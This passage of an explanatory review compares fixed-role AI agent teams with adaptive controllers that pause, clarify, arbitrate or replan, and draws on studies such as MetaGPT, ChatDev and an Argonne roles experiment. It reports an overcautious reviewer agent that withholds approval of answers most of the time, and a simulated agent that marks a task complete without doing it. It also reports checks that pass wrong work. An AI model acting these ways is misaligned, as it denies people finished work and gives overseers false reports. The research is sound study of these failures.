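# Adaptive control of AI agent teams: pausing, clarifying, arbitrating and replanning compared with fixed roles

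## What an agent team is and what a role fixes

An agent team is a group of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages or files. Each agent runs on a language model, a program that reads text and produces more of it. Before work starts, a designer usually gives every agent a role, such as planner, coder or reviewer. Under fixed role assignment, agents keep these roles until the run ends. Adaptive control instead uses a controller that watches the work and may change how the team does it. The controller can be a program, an agent or a person.

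A controller can leave the team alone or intervene in four ways. Pausing suspends some or all of the work so that it can resume later. Clarifying gets missing information from the user or another agent. Arbitrating settles a disagreement between agents by a stated procedure. Replanning changes the remaining steps and, if needed, the team's roles or members.

"Adaptive governance loop" is a convenient label, but not an established technical term, for a controller that repeatedly cycles through these actions. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this design separately. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that earlier surveys treated collaboration between agents and self-improvement by agents as separate subjects, and that none systematically covered tracing a team's failure to its cause.

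### Agents and teams

An agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps, for example to run code or send messages, whereas a language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. Qi and colleagues describe the steps as a loop of observation, reasoning, action and reflection. An agent fixing a broken program, for instance, reads the error message, guesses the cause, edits a line, runs the program again and reads the new output. Each round starts from the results of the last, so an early wrong guess can affect every later step.

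Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run several such agents as a team. The documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, lists four parts. A lead starts the team and assigns work, teammates do the work in separate sessions, a shared task list shows which items are pending, in progress or complete, and a mailbox carries messages between agents. A teammate that finishes an item can claim the next free one without waiting for the lead. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same item, and nobody can claim an item that depends on unfinished work until that work is done. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and warns that a team uses significantly more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure usage) than a single session.

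Agent teams can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent team of any size by three choices, written T = (R, Π, M). R is the roles, or what each agent is responsible for. Π is coordination, or how agents interact, for example by passing work from one role to the next or by working in parallel on separate copies of the code. M is knowledge management, or how the team keeps and shares what it has learned, such as in an archive of past attempts or in messages with a set format.

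The three choices overlap a little, since a mailbox serves both Π and M. The notation is useful mainly because it separates the team from its product. A system can keep improving its answer while T never changes, and Cao and colleagues observe that most existing frameworks for the open-ended programming problems they study work this way. In those frameworks, people settle all three choices before the run begins.

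### Four things in one role

A role is the set of instructions that set out what one agent does, what it must not do and what it may decide. It looks like a job title followed by a paragraph of description. As Qi and colleagues note, many teams run every agent on the same underlying model, so a planner and a reviewer differ mainly in their prompts. In their survey, a role's capability includes the agent's skill, what it can observe, what actions it can take and how it can influence other agents. In practice, a role fixes the agent's work, the information it sees, the tools it can use and the decisions it can make.

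In Claude Code, a role is a short text file that defines a subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands a piece of work. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the body of the file becomes the helper's standing instructions, which define its work. The helper has its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and starts without the history of the main conversation, which limits its information. The file can also list the tools the helper is allowed or denied. The documentation's sample code reviewer, for example, can read and search files but has no tool for editing them. A permission setting determines which actions the helper can take without a person's approval.

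That last item concerns decision rights, meaning the power to make particular choices for the team, such as submitting an answer. Designers sometimes grant or withhold these rights without noticing, because limiting an agent's tools has the same effect. The read-only reviewer can object to a bad line of code, but someone else decides whether to change it. Claude Code also denies subagents the tool for asking the user questions, even when the role file lists it. The exception is a fork, a copy of the main conversation that keeps all its tools. An ordinary subagent that notices a gap in the request can report it to another agent, but cannot use that tool to ask the user.

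Role names can mislead about who decides. In a Claude Code team, a teammate may have to send the lead a plan for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic explains that the software approves the request in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reading the plan. The usual permission checks on edits and commands still apply.

A role can also include prohibitions. One team that Cao and colleagues studied was trying to speed up code for graphics chips. One agent's only job was to debug a single difficult component, while a second agent improved the main code. Neither could touch the other's part, so a failure in the debugging would not hold up the rest of the work.

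### MetaGPT and ChatDev

Two systems from 2023 became the classic examples of fixed roles, and both imitate a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Each has a profile, a goal and constraints. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code. Work moves in a set order from a requirements document to a system design, a division of tasks, code and tests. The agents put their documents in a shared pool and subscribe to the kinds relevant to their role, so the architect mainly reads the product manager's documents. An agent starts only when it has received everything it depends on.

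*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses conversation where MetaGPT uses documents. Its roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and the work moves through design, coding and testing phases. For each subtask, the system pairs an instructor with an assistant. The two talk until they agree on a solution or reach a limit of ten rounds, and only the solution passes to the next phase. Each agent's prompt specifies its objectives, tools, conversation rules, stopping conditions and behaviour to avoid.

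Both groups tested whether the roles helped by removing them. With only an engineer, Hong and colleagues got code that did not work, scoring 1 on a four-point scale, and that needed 10 corrections by hand. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4 and cut the corrections to 2.5. The gain is large, but it comes from two tasks, and the bigger team cost about 50% more per run, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the roles from that of the extra spending.

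When Qian and colleagues kept the agents but deleted the role descriptions from their prompts, the combined quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, a bigger drop than any other removal caused. The programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role description included a preference for them, but wrote command-line programs without that line. So some of the benefit came from extra instructions about the product, which a designer could in principle have given to a single agent.

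Each paper also reports that its own system is better. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for working code and ChatDev 2.25. On a different set of tasks, Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. These scores come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to how well a team would do now, though the designs remain more relevant.

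### Why designers fix roles

It would be easy to treat fixed roles as a habit borrowed from human offices. There are better reasons for them than that.

A narrow role helps an agent focus by keeping out irrelevant text, which would compete with the text that matters in its context window. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's orders. It reads the full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. MetaGPT's subscriptions and ChatDev's rule of passing on only solutions serve the same purpose.

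Roles also let agents work in parallel, so several searchers with separate briefs can cover more material than one agent. The gain depends heavily on the task. Anthropic, writing about its own research system, judged that teams were a poor fit where agents must share the same context or depend on one another at many points, and that most coding offers less work that can be done in parallel than research does. The current Claude Code documentation similarly recommends a single session or subagents over a team for sequential work or edits to the same file.

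A second agent can also check the first agent's work. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a reviewer that did not choose the implementation can criticise it without contradicting its own work. But a reviewer can only check against what its role lets it see, and the slides caution that isolating agents does not automatically improve quality.

Clear responsibility is probably the most practical reason for giving agents roles. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic's developers fixed this mainly by rewriting prompts, and concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Stronger models have not removed this need. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in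 emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

Rewriting roles in the middle of a run puts these benefits at risk. Qi and colleagues make the general point that static roles reduce the effort of coordination but cope badly when the task changes, while dynamic roles adapt but add overhead because agents must keep working out who is doing what.

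### When the task itself is unclear

Focus, parallel work, checking and clear responsibility all help a team that knows what it is supposed to produce, but often the team does not know. Qian and colleagues acknowledged that ChatDev's agents, given a vague request for an information management system, might write in fixed placeholder values where the program should have read from a database.

Task ambiguity is missing or unclear information about a task's goal, inputs, constraints or context. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified these four kinds by looking at how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company and asking what information would have prevented each failure.

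- The goal is unclear when the agent cannot tell what to deliver or what counts as done. "Write the summary" leaves open for whom and at what length.
- An input is unclear when the agent cannot tell which source, file or system to use, as with "use the latest dataset" in a company that has several.
- A constraint is a rule, method or threshold for the work. "List top customers" lacks one, since "top" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders.
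- Context is the background that a colleague would take for granted. "Send the report to the team" works only for someone who knows which team.

Pu and colleagues also distinguish semantic ambiguity from underspecification. A semantically ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer. An underspecified request lacks something the agent needs to succeed. Task ambiguity, as defined above, includes both, and a single seemingly clear phrase can involve both.

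For example, a user at a retail company asks a team of three agents with fixed roles for a table of "quarterly revenue", without saying whether the quarters are fiscal or calendar. The planner reads the request and writes the steps, which don't specify the type of quarter either. The executor receives the plan, queries the sales database and builds the table. The reviewer receives the plan and the finished table, and may approve the table or send it back.

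Suppose the company's fiscal year begins on 1 February. Its first fiscal quarter then runs from February to April, while the first calendar quarter runs from January to March. Either version of the table would have four rows and plausible totals, so no one could tell from the finished table which version the user meant. Of the four kinds of gap, this is a context gap if the company has a convention that every employee knows, and a constraint gap if the user never chose a rule for grouping the months.

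The role descriptions do not specify who decides what the request means. The planner decides by default, because it alone sees the user's words and it writes first. Its instructions ask for a plan, and "quarterly" looks like an ordinary word that needs no explanation. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas plainly missing information could prompt them to ask.

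The planner writes a plan that begins by adding up revenue for January to March, without asking first or stating in the plan that it has made a choice.

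## How fixed roles fail when the task is unclear

If the user wanted fiscal quarters, the first line of the plan is wrong, but the executor or the reviewer could still catch the mistake before the user receives anything. Whether they do depends on what each can see, what its job covers, what it may decide and what it checks the work against.

### A guess becomes an instruction

The executor receives only the plan, so it can't detect that the planner guessed the months in "Add up revenue for January to March". It writes a correct query for the wrong period and labels the result "Q1".

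A single agent could easily have made the same guess, but it would still have the user's words in its context window when it opened the sales database. If it then found a column named "fiscal_quarter", it could connect the column to those words and reconsider its guess. In the fixed team, the executor would find the column but couldn't make that connection, because only the planner has the user's words.

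*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in forecasting. Agents worked one after another to estimate a probability, and the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The team committed to a confident number anyway. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### A problem falls between two roles

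Even if the executor notices the "fiscal_quarter" column, its job is to carry out the plan, and the planner, whose job was to interpret the request, has already finished. Neither role includes reporting a mismatch between the plan and the data, so the executor might mention it but has no particular reason to.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) describes a team of agents that was trying to log in to a phone service. One agent had information about which username format the service accepted, and a supervisor agent supplied the login details. The first agent did not share the information and the supervisor did not request it. The logins kept failing, although a single question would probably have fixed the problem.

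A request can also involve two roles from the start. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated customer-service system one message asking for a cheaper subscription plan and a repair to a broken analytics feature. GPT-5.5 passed all ten trials as a single agent with every tool. As a coordinator that had to delegate to separate billing and support specialists, it passed only one and often completed only half of the request. Gemma 4, by contrast, passed no trials as a single agent and ten with specialists. Dividing work between specialists can therefore leave part of a request undone, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

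### The agent that sees the problem may not act on it

The reviewer may also flag the table as possibly wrong, perhaps because many retailers start their fiscal year in February. But if it sends the table back, the executor runs the same plan again and produces the same table. Someone needs to ask the user or change the plan, and the reviewer isn't allowed to do either.

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer in which this happens regularly. All the agents see the same business data, but each may propose only certain actions. For example, the quality engineer can detect a defective batch, but only the supply lead can put it on hold.

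The agents often got around the limits of their roles by sending messages. In one case, the supply lead noticed that six products were switched off as out of stock even though they were in stock. It didn't have permission to switch them back on, so it messaged the demand lead, which switched them on. Without the message, the products would have stayed off, because the demand lead had the same data but was working on something else.

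In a worse case, the supply lead found 19 out-of-stock products still on sale and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent back detailed replies full of data but paused none of the products and marked the task complete.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the company on ten business problems, twice each. It took the expected action in 11 of the 20 runs and did part of what was needed in another four. They did not test a second company in which the agent that spotted a problem could also fix it, so we can't tell how many of the other runs failed because of the split in authority.

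### The checker tests against the wrong reading

The reviewer in the revenue example compares the table with the plan, finds that they match, and most likely doesn't suspect a problem. It never saw the user's request, so its approval is correct about the documents it has but isn't evidence about what the user meant. Adding two more reviewers with the same documents wouldn't help.

Cemri and Pan describe a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, although the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess. Newer models still have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies Cemri and Pan's categories to three of them and reports that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other category. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures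 were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is expected, since a check that passes a wrong answer is faulty almost by definition. Some other categories separated the runs much less clearly. For example, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

### How often these failures occur

Cemri and Pan collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Each trace is a record of one run's messages and actions. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification of the result.

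Disobeying a role made up 1.5% of all labelled failures, and failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8%. The percentage of runs that failed for either reason may be different, because these figures count failures rather than runs.

Agents mostly stayed in their roles, then. If fixed roles cause trouble, it is probably less because agents stray from them than because agents follow them when the situation requires something else. The clarification figure is harder to interpret. Annotators can only apply that label if they can see from the trace that an agent should have asked, and a planner that picks calendar quarters without comment leaves them little evidence. Many of the tasks were also maths and programming problems, which give agents fewer reasons to ask. The models are old by now, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current teams.

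More recently, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted failures in 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer. In most of the debates, several agents answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample.

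In 62.1% of the failed debates, the agents kept a wrong framing after a correction or a competing interpretation had appeared. A separate comparison of failed and successful debates found this in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Simple misreadings of the question were among the easier mistakes to correct. So a team can often recover from a wrong first interpretation if it drops the interpretation when someone challenges it.

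Roles were a minor factor in the debate failures that Pitre and colleagues studied. In about 12% of the failed debates (393), the division of roles or access left agents without information or badly coordinated. But when they compared setups that differed only in whether the agents had explicit roles, they detected no effect on how often debates failed. Access to evidence mattered much more. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

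That last result fits the idea that a team that lacks information needs that information more than a new structure. But the support is only indirect, because retrieving a document is different from asking a user what they meant. A debate also differs from the revenue team in that every debater normally sees the original question. The agents were mostly small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and the study did not cover teams that develop software over long periods or coordinate mainly through shared files.

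### What happens when the roles are removed

In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), Yang, Thakur and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Houston directly tested what happens without the roles, which a count of failures can't show. Their agent team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, much like the revenue team. In each run, one of three open-weight models (gemma-4, gpt-oss or Llama-3.3) played all three agents. The tasks were competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and, for gemma-4 and gpt-oss, college science problems from SciBench.

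Each run lasted at most six cycles, and the planner, executor and reviewer each took one turn per cycle. If the reviewer approved the current answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator, another language model that had access to the correct answer. The evaluator either passed the answer, which ended the run, or failed it and returned a hint. If the reviewer did not approve, the team started another cycle without submitting an answer.

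For the comparison, Yang and colleagues deleted the role instructions. All three agents got the same short prompt telling them to work together on the problem and continue the work so far. The number of agents, their order, the evaluator and the budget of model calls stayed the same. The third agent still decided when to submit, but nobody had told it that it was a reviewer. (Agents that choose their own roles as they go are a different design again.)

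The roles did create a division of labour. With roles, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles, mainly because the planner was instructed not to answer. Without roles, the team in effect became three solvers working in turn, and the figure was at least 85% for every model on the maths problems.

This made no difference to the accuracy of the first submitted answer for gemma-4 or Llama-3.3, and gpt-oss was about five percentage points more accurate without roles. These results are not very surprising, because the same model fills every role, so a planner that solves the whole problem has the same abilities as an executor.

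The two teams differed more after a wrong first answer. Yang and colleagues measured recovery, the share of runs with a wrong first answer that still ended with a correct one. With gemma-4 on the maths problems, recovery was 22.2% with roles and 60.9% without. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were later solved only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with roles. Final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without. The team without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

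### The reviewer's gate

The main reason seems to be that the reviewer alone decided whether to submit an answer to the evaluator, and it often did not. In gemma-4's runs on the maths problems where the first answer was wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of the 316 such runs with roles, the team submitted nothing and so got no feedback.

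The reviewer's prompt barred it from approving an answer in a cycle that had just received a fail, but this rule applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles, when it was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the team without roles refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will go looking for flaws, which seems plausible.

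They then tested the gate by removing it, keeping every role prompt word for word but submitting the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 maths problems, recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613. The team without roles scored 0.549 on the same problems, but the difference between 0.613 and 0.549 was too small to detect reliably.

| Team (gemma-4, maths problems) | Problems in the test | Recovery |
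|---|---|---|
| Roles, reviewer decides when to submit | 1,600 | 0.222 |
| No roles, agents see the feedback | 1,600 | 0.609 |
| No roles, agents do not see the feedback | 1,600 | 0.051 |
| Roles, reviewer decides when to submit (repeat run) | 400 | 0.198 |
| Roles, team submits in every cycle | 400 | 0.613 |

The third row of the table shows how this kind of experiment can mislead. In many systems, feedback reaches an agent through a slot in its role prompt, so deleting the prompt also deletes the feedback. When Yang and colleagues withheld feedback from the team without roles, it kept submitting answers without being told they were wrong, and in 84.5% of its failed runs it never changed its answer. Anyone who compared only that team with the team that had roles would have concluded that roles help recovery.

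Another analysis also suggests that the number of submissions matters. When Yang and colleagues cut off the runs without roles after as many verdicts as the team with roles had received, the recovery gap almost vanished. But this comparison is crude, because a run that ends after one failed answer cannot recover, and many pairs therefore had to tie at zero. The result does not show that the two teams use feedback equally well.

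### Enforcing the roles strictly

A role described only in a paragraph of text may be too weak. Yang and colleagues also tested roles enforced by the system, giving each agent a fixed message format that made it impossible to step outside its role. The planner's format, for instance, had no field for an answer, and the reviewer could accept or criticise the executor's answer but not write its own.

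This made the reviewer less reluctant to approve, and Llama-3.3's recovery rose from 0.014 to 0.139. But agents sometimes sent messages that broke the format. The system then asked for a new message, and it ended the run after a limited number of attempts. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs never finished, compared with at most 2.5% in any other condition.

Strict enforcement reduced gemma-4's final accuracy by about two percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models. These results count unfinished runs as wrong, as Yang and colleagues had committed to do in advance. Dropping those runs would have made all three models appear to improve, which would have been misleading because the strict format itself had ended them.

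### How far the Argonne result reaches

The biggest limitation is that the evaluator has the correct answer and uses it to write hints. Each extra submission therefore brings the team reliable help without penalty, which favours whichever team submits most. Few teams at work have such an evaluator. The revenue team, for example, could not send its user six draft tables and ask which one was right. A cautious reviewer could be valuable where each evaluation costs money or a wrong answer does damage.

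The main comparison was also exploratory. Yang and colleagues added the team with feedback but no roles after fixing their original dataset and analysis plan, although they wrote down its design before collecting its data. They ran the forced-submission test once, with one model. The scoring software graded the last answer a team submitted but recorded the last answer the team held. For gemma-4's team with roles, these differed in 17% of the maths runs with a wrong first answer. Correcting for this mismatch narrows the recovery gap and, in the comparison with equal numbers of verdicts, gives the team with roles a small advantage.

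I still take the result seriously because the gap for gemma-4 is large, the direction is the same in all five comparisons, and the forced-submission test changes the one factor that is supposed to matter.

But this result is about recovering from errors. A competition maths problem contains everything the solver needs and has one correct answer, so no agent has to work out what the user meant. The reviewer also refused too often, whereas the reviewer in the revenue example approves too easily. In both cases, a role gave one agent an important decision without the information to make it well.

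### A small test with a vague request

A small experiment by Stettler and colleagues provides direct evidence on ambiguity. They work for Skilder, which sells one of the three designs they compared.

The simplest of the three designs is a single agent that sees every tool from the start. The second has a coordinator that can only delegate to specialist agents, one for each area, such as support, billing or security. This design is the closest to a team with fixed roles. In the third, Skilder's own, a single agent starts with a short catalogue of roles and loads a role's instructions and tools when it needs them. It can load a second role later, and the server blocks the tools of any role the agent has not loaded.

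Each design received a billing complaint too vague to show which area it belonged to. To pass, the system had to take a sensible first step without committing to the wrong area or acting too soon. Successful runs typically began by looking up the customer. Six models tried this ten times with each design, using simulated tools.

| Model | Single agent, all tools | Coordinator and specialists | Skilder |
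|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Mean | 93.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

On average, the single agent with all the tools did best and Skilder's design, which loads roles as needed, did worst. These averages are misleading because Ministral failed all ten trials with Skilder. Without that model, Skilder's mean would be 92%, against 94% for the single agent and 88% for the fixed specialists. Stettler and colleagues attribute Skilder's lower scores on such ordinary tasks mainly to weaker models struggling with the extra steps needed to find and load a role. This difficulty has little to do with how well a model handles a vague request.

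The specialists passed 51 of 60 trials and the single agent passed 56. The whole difference comes from Qwen and Ministral. The three strongest models passed every trial with every design, so the task was too easy to show a difference between the designs for them. The designs also differed in more than their roles, since the coordinator and its specialists made extra model calls and received instructions in a different form.

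Most importantly, the test used a single request, and a system passed if its first step was sensible. It could pass without ever finding out what the customer wanted. The revenue planner's mistake would be hard to catch this way, because adding up January to March is also a sensible first step for a table of quarterly revenue.

None of these studies properly tests whether fixed roles do worse when the task is unclear. A proper test would vary how much information a task leaves out and whether the team's roles can change, while giving every team the same budget. The claim therefore rests mostly on arguments like the revenue example, along with evidence that teams with fixed roles can be slow to recover from other kinds of mistakes.

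## The control loop: what it watches and how it chooses

A controller could catch the revenue planner's guess if its designer let it see the user's request, the plan and the database's column names, which the roles keep separate. It could then detect that "quarterly" had become "January to March" without anyone deciding on the change. It would also need the authority to interrupt, which the reviewer didn't have.

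### One cycle

The controller works in a cycle of five steps. It collects signals from the team's messages, logs, task list and budget. It estimates what could be wrong and how likely each possibility is. It then chooses whether to let the team continue or to intervene, acts on that choice, and checks whether the problem has gone away.

```
repeat until the task is finished or the budget runs out:
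    signals = read messages, logs, task list and budget
    problem = diagnose(signals)
    for option in [continue, pause, clarify, arbitrate, replan]:
        total[option] = cost(option) + expected_remaining_loss(option, problem)
    carry out the option with the lowest total
    check whether the problem has gone, and record the result
```

After acting, the controller needs to check that it has resolved the problem. If it asks which quarters the user wants and the user replies "the usual ones", the controller has carried out its action but the gap is still there. Without a check, it would restart the team on another guess. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) make a related point about single agents in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Choosing what text goes into a model's context improves the input to each step, but the system needs feedback to detect that the work has drifted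 or to recover from an error.

According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a controller can watch task progress, shared results, which agents are available, the state of resources, changes in the environment and records of failures. Agents may describe their progress vaguely, so it helps to keep these records in a fixed format. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research team that uses a ledger in which every item has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. This makes it harder for an agent to report unfinished work as finished.

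Six signals are especially useful, and each suggests an action.

| Signal | How it might look in the revenue team | Action it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | No item on the task list has changed for several rounds | Replan |
| Repeated steps | The executor runs the same failing query again | Replan |
| Disagreement | The executor and the reviewer give different months for "Q1" | Arbitrate |
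| Missing information | The request does not say which kind of quarter | Clarify |
| Irreversible next step | An agent is about to email the table to the board | Pause until someone confirms |
| Budget spent | Most of the tokens are gone and half the table is missing | Replan for a smaller result, or pause and report |

The table is only a starting point, because one signal can have several causes. If the executor and the reviewer disagree about when the first quarter begins, the controller should ask the user rather than hold a vote. Neither agent knows what the user meant, so a vote would only choose between their guesses.

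Some signals also predict failure only weakly. Repeated steps, for example, are common in successful runs too, as the failure counts for Gemini 3 Flash showed. At those rates, if half of all runs fail, seeing a repeated step raises the chance of failure from 50% to only about 55%. A controller that replanned at every repetition would disrupt many runs that were going well.

### Choosing the cheapest option

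In the middle of the pseudocode, the controller chooses between continuing and the four interventions. It adds each option's cost to the expected loss after taking that option, and picks the option with the lowest total.

Suppose the revenue planner is about to write its first line, and there is a 0.3 chance that it will use the wrong kind of quarter. Redoing the work would take 30 actions, where an action is one step by an agent, such as a database query. Guessing therefore adds an expected 0.3 × 30 = 9 actions later. Asking the user adds delay and takes attention, together equivalent to 4 actions, and a reliable answer removes the risk, so the controller asks because 4 is less than 9.

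The other three options need figures too. Those below are invented, like the rest of the example, but they show how the comparison works.

| Option | Cost now | Expected remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the guess | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pause and do nothing else | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Clarify with the user | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Arbitrate between two agents | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Replan to deliver both tables, clearly labelled | 6 | 0 | 6 |

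Pausing and arbitrating do badly here because neither adds information about what the user wants. Delivering both tables ranks second, and it would rank first if the user were hard to reach and asking a question carried a penalty of 10.

The controller should ask rather than guess whenever the chance of error times 30 exceeds 4, which means whenever that chance is above about 0.13. A question is therefore still worthwhile when the planner is 85% sure of its reading.

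The 30 used to set that threshold covers the team's work but not the harm to a user who takes the wrong table into a board meeting. If including that harm raised the loss to the equivalent of 100 actions, the threshold would drop to 0.04. The 4 depends on how many machine steps a minute of someone's attention is worth, which somebody has to judge before the controller can calculate anything. All of these figures apply at the start of the task, since a question usually loses value as the work goes on.

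The user's answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how an agent should treat apparent changes in a user's preferences, analyzes this case for a question with a fixed penalty and a known probability of a wrong answer. Always asking beats the best policy that never asks when the chance of error without asking is greater than the chance of a wrong answer plus the penalty, measured as a fraction of the loss from one error. If the user gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the revenue team's threshold rises from 0.13 to about 0.18. Asking then takes an expected 4 + 0.05 × 30 = 5.5 actions, still well below 9.

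### Howard's bidding company

The rule comes from decision analysis. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), defines the value of information as the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28. If a clairvoyant told the company its own cost, the expected profit would rise to 28/96, whereas learning the lowest rival bid instead would double it from 27/96 to 54/96.

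The rival's bid is 27 times as valuable to know as the company's own cost, even though its range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival's bid can win any contract it wants by bidding just below it. Knowing its own cost only stops it from bidding where it would lose money.

The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real investigation. For the revenue team, that limit is 9 actions, the whole expected loss from guessing. A question that takes more than 9 actions is never worth asking, however good the answer.

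Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. If the company's fiscal year began on 1 January, the planner might not know which kind of quarter the user meant, but the answer wouldn't matter because both tables would be identical. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask about the facts that matter or about any that are missing. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts hidden, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The test also includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged.

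### When more thinking is not worth it

A controller also has to decide how long it and the agents should keep thinking. In 1968, James Matheson applied Howard's approach to calculation itself. In a dollar version of the bidding problem, a complete analysis of the company's costs added $472 to the expected profit after subtracting the cost of the analysis. A rough simulation with three samples added $820, because it captured much of the benefit at about half the cost.

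Computer scientists call this kind of choice metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the subject, includes both monitoring and controlling the reasoning, and a team's controller does both for a group of agents. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea for computers in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. According to Liu's (1999) notes on the book, a computation is not worth doing if it takes more time than the gain is worth, or if no result could change what the system does next. The second condition would rule out extra reviewers for the revenue table.

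Metareasoning takes time because working out whether to think is itself a form of thinking. Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by looking only one step ahead. This can fail when two pieces of information are useful only together. For example, a team might need to find out both whether the user wants fiscal quarters and when the fiscal year starts. Either answer alone is not much help, so a controller that evaluates each question separately might ask neither.

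*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the decision to interrupt a user mid-task to Howard and to Russell and Wefald. The mathematics predates language models, and the new step is trying to get the probabilities from one.

### Where the probabilities come from

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that follows the rule directly. The language model starts by giving a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it imagines the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. The net value of a question q is then

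net value of q = Σ p(y | q) · V(after answer y) − V(now) − c

where p(y | q) is the chance of answer y, V is the expected value of the best available action, and c is the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities and repeats. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping with vague requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives keeps asking questions until the model's confidence passes a set level, which doesn't account for the stakes. Being 80% sure is fine for guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, but less so for a diagnosis worth 10.

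The result is encouraging, but it comes from single agents on tasks where the researchers had already set the value of each outcome and the penalty for asking a question. A controller for a team would also have to estimate the value of each outcome, and compare five kinds of action instead of two.

The controller would also need calibrated probabilities, meaning that things it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that an agent can balance exploring against acting only if it has both these probabilities and the costs. Suppose the revenue controller puts the chance of a wrong reading at 0.05 when it is really 0.3. It compares an expected loss of 1.5 actions with the 4 actions a question would take and tells the team to carry on, although the true expected loss is 9 actions.

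### What false alarms cost

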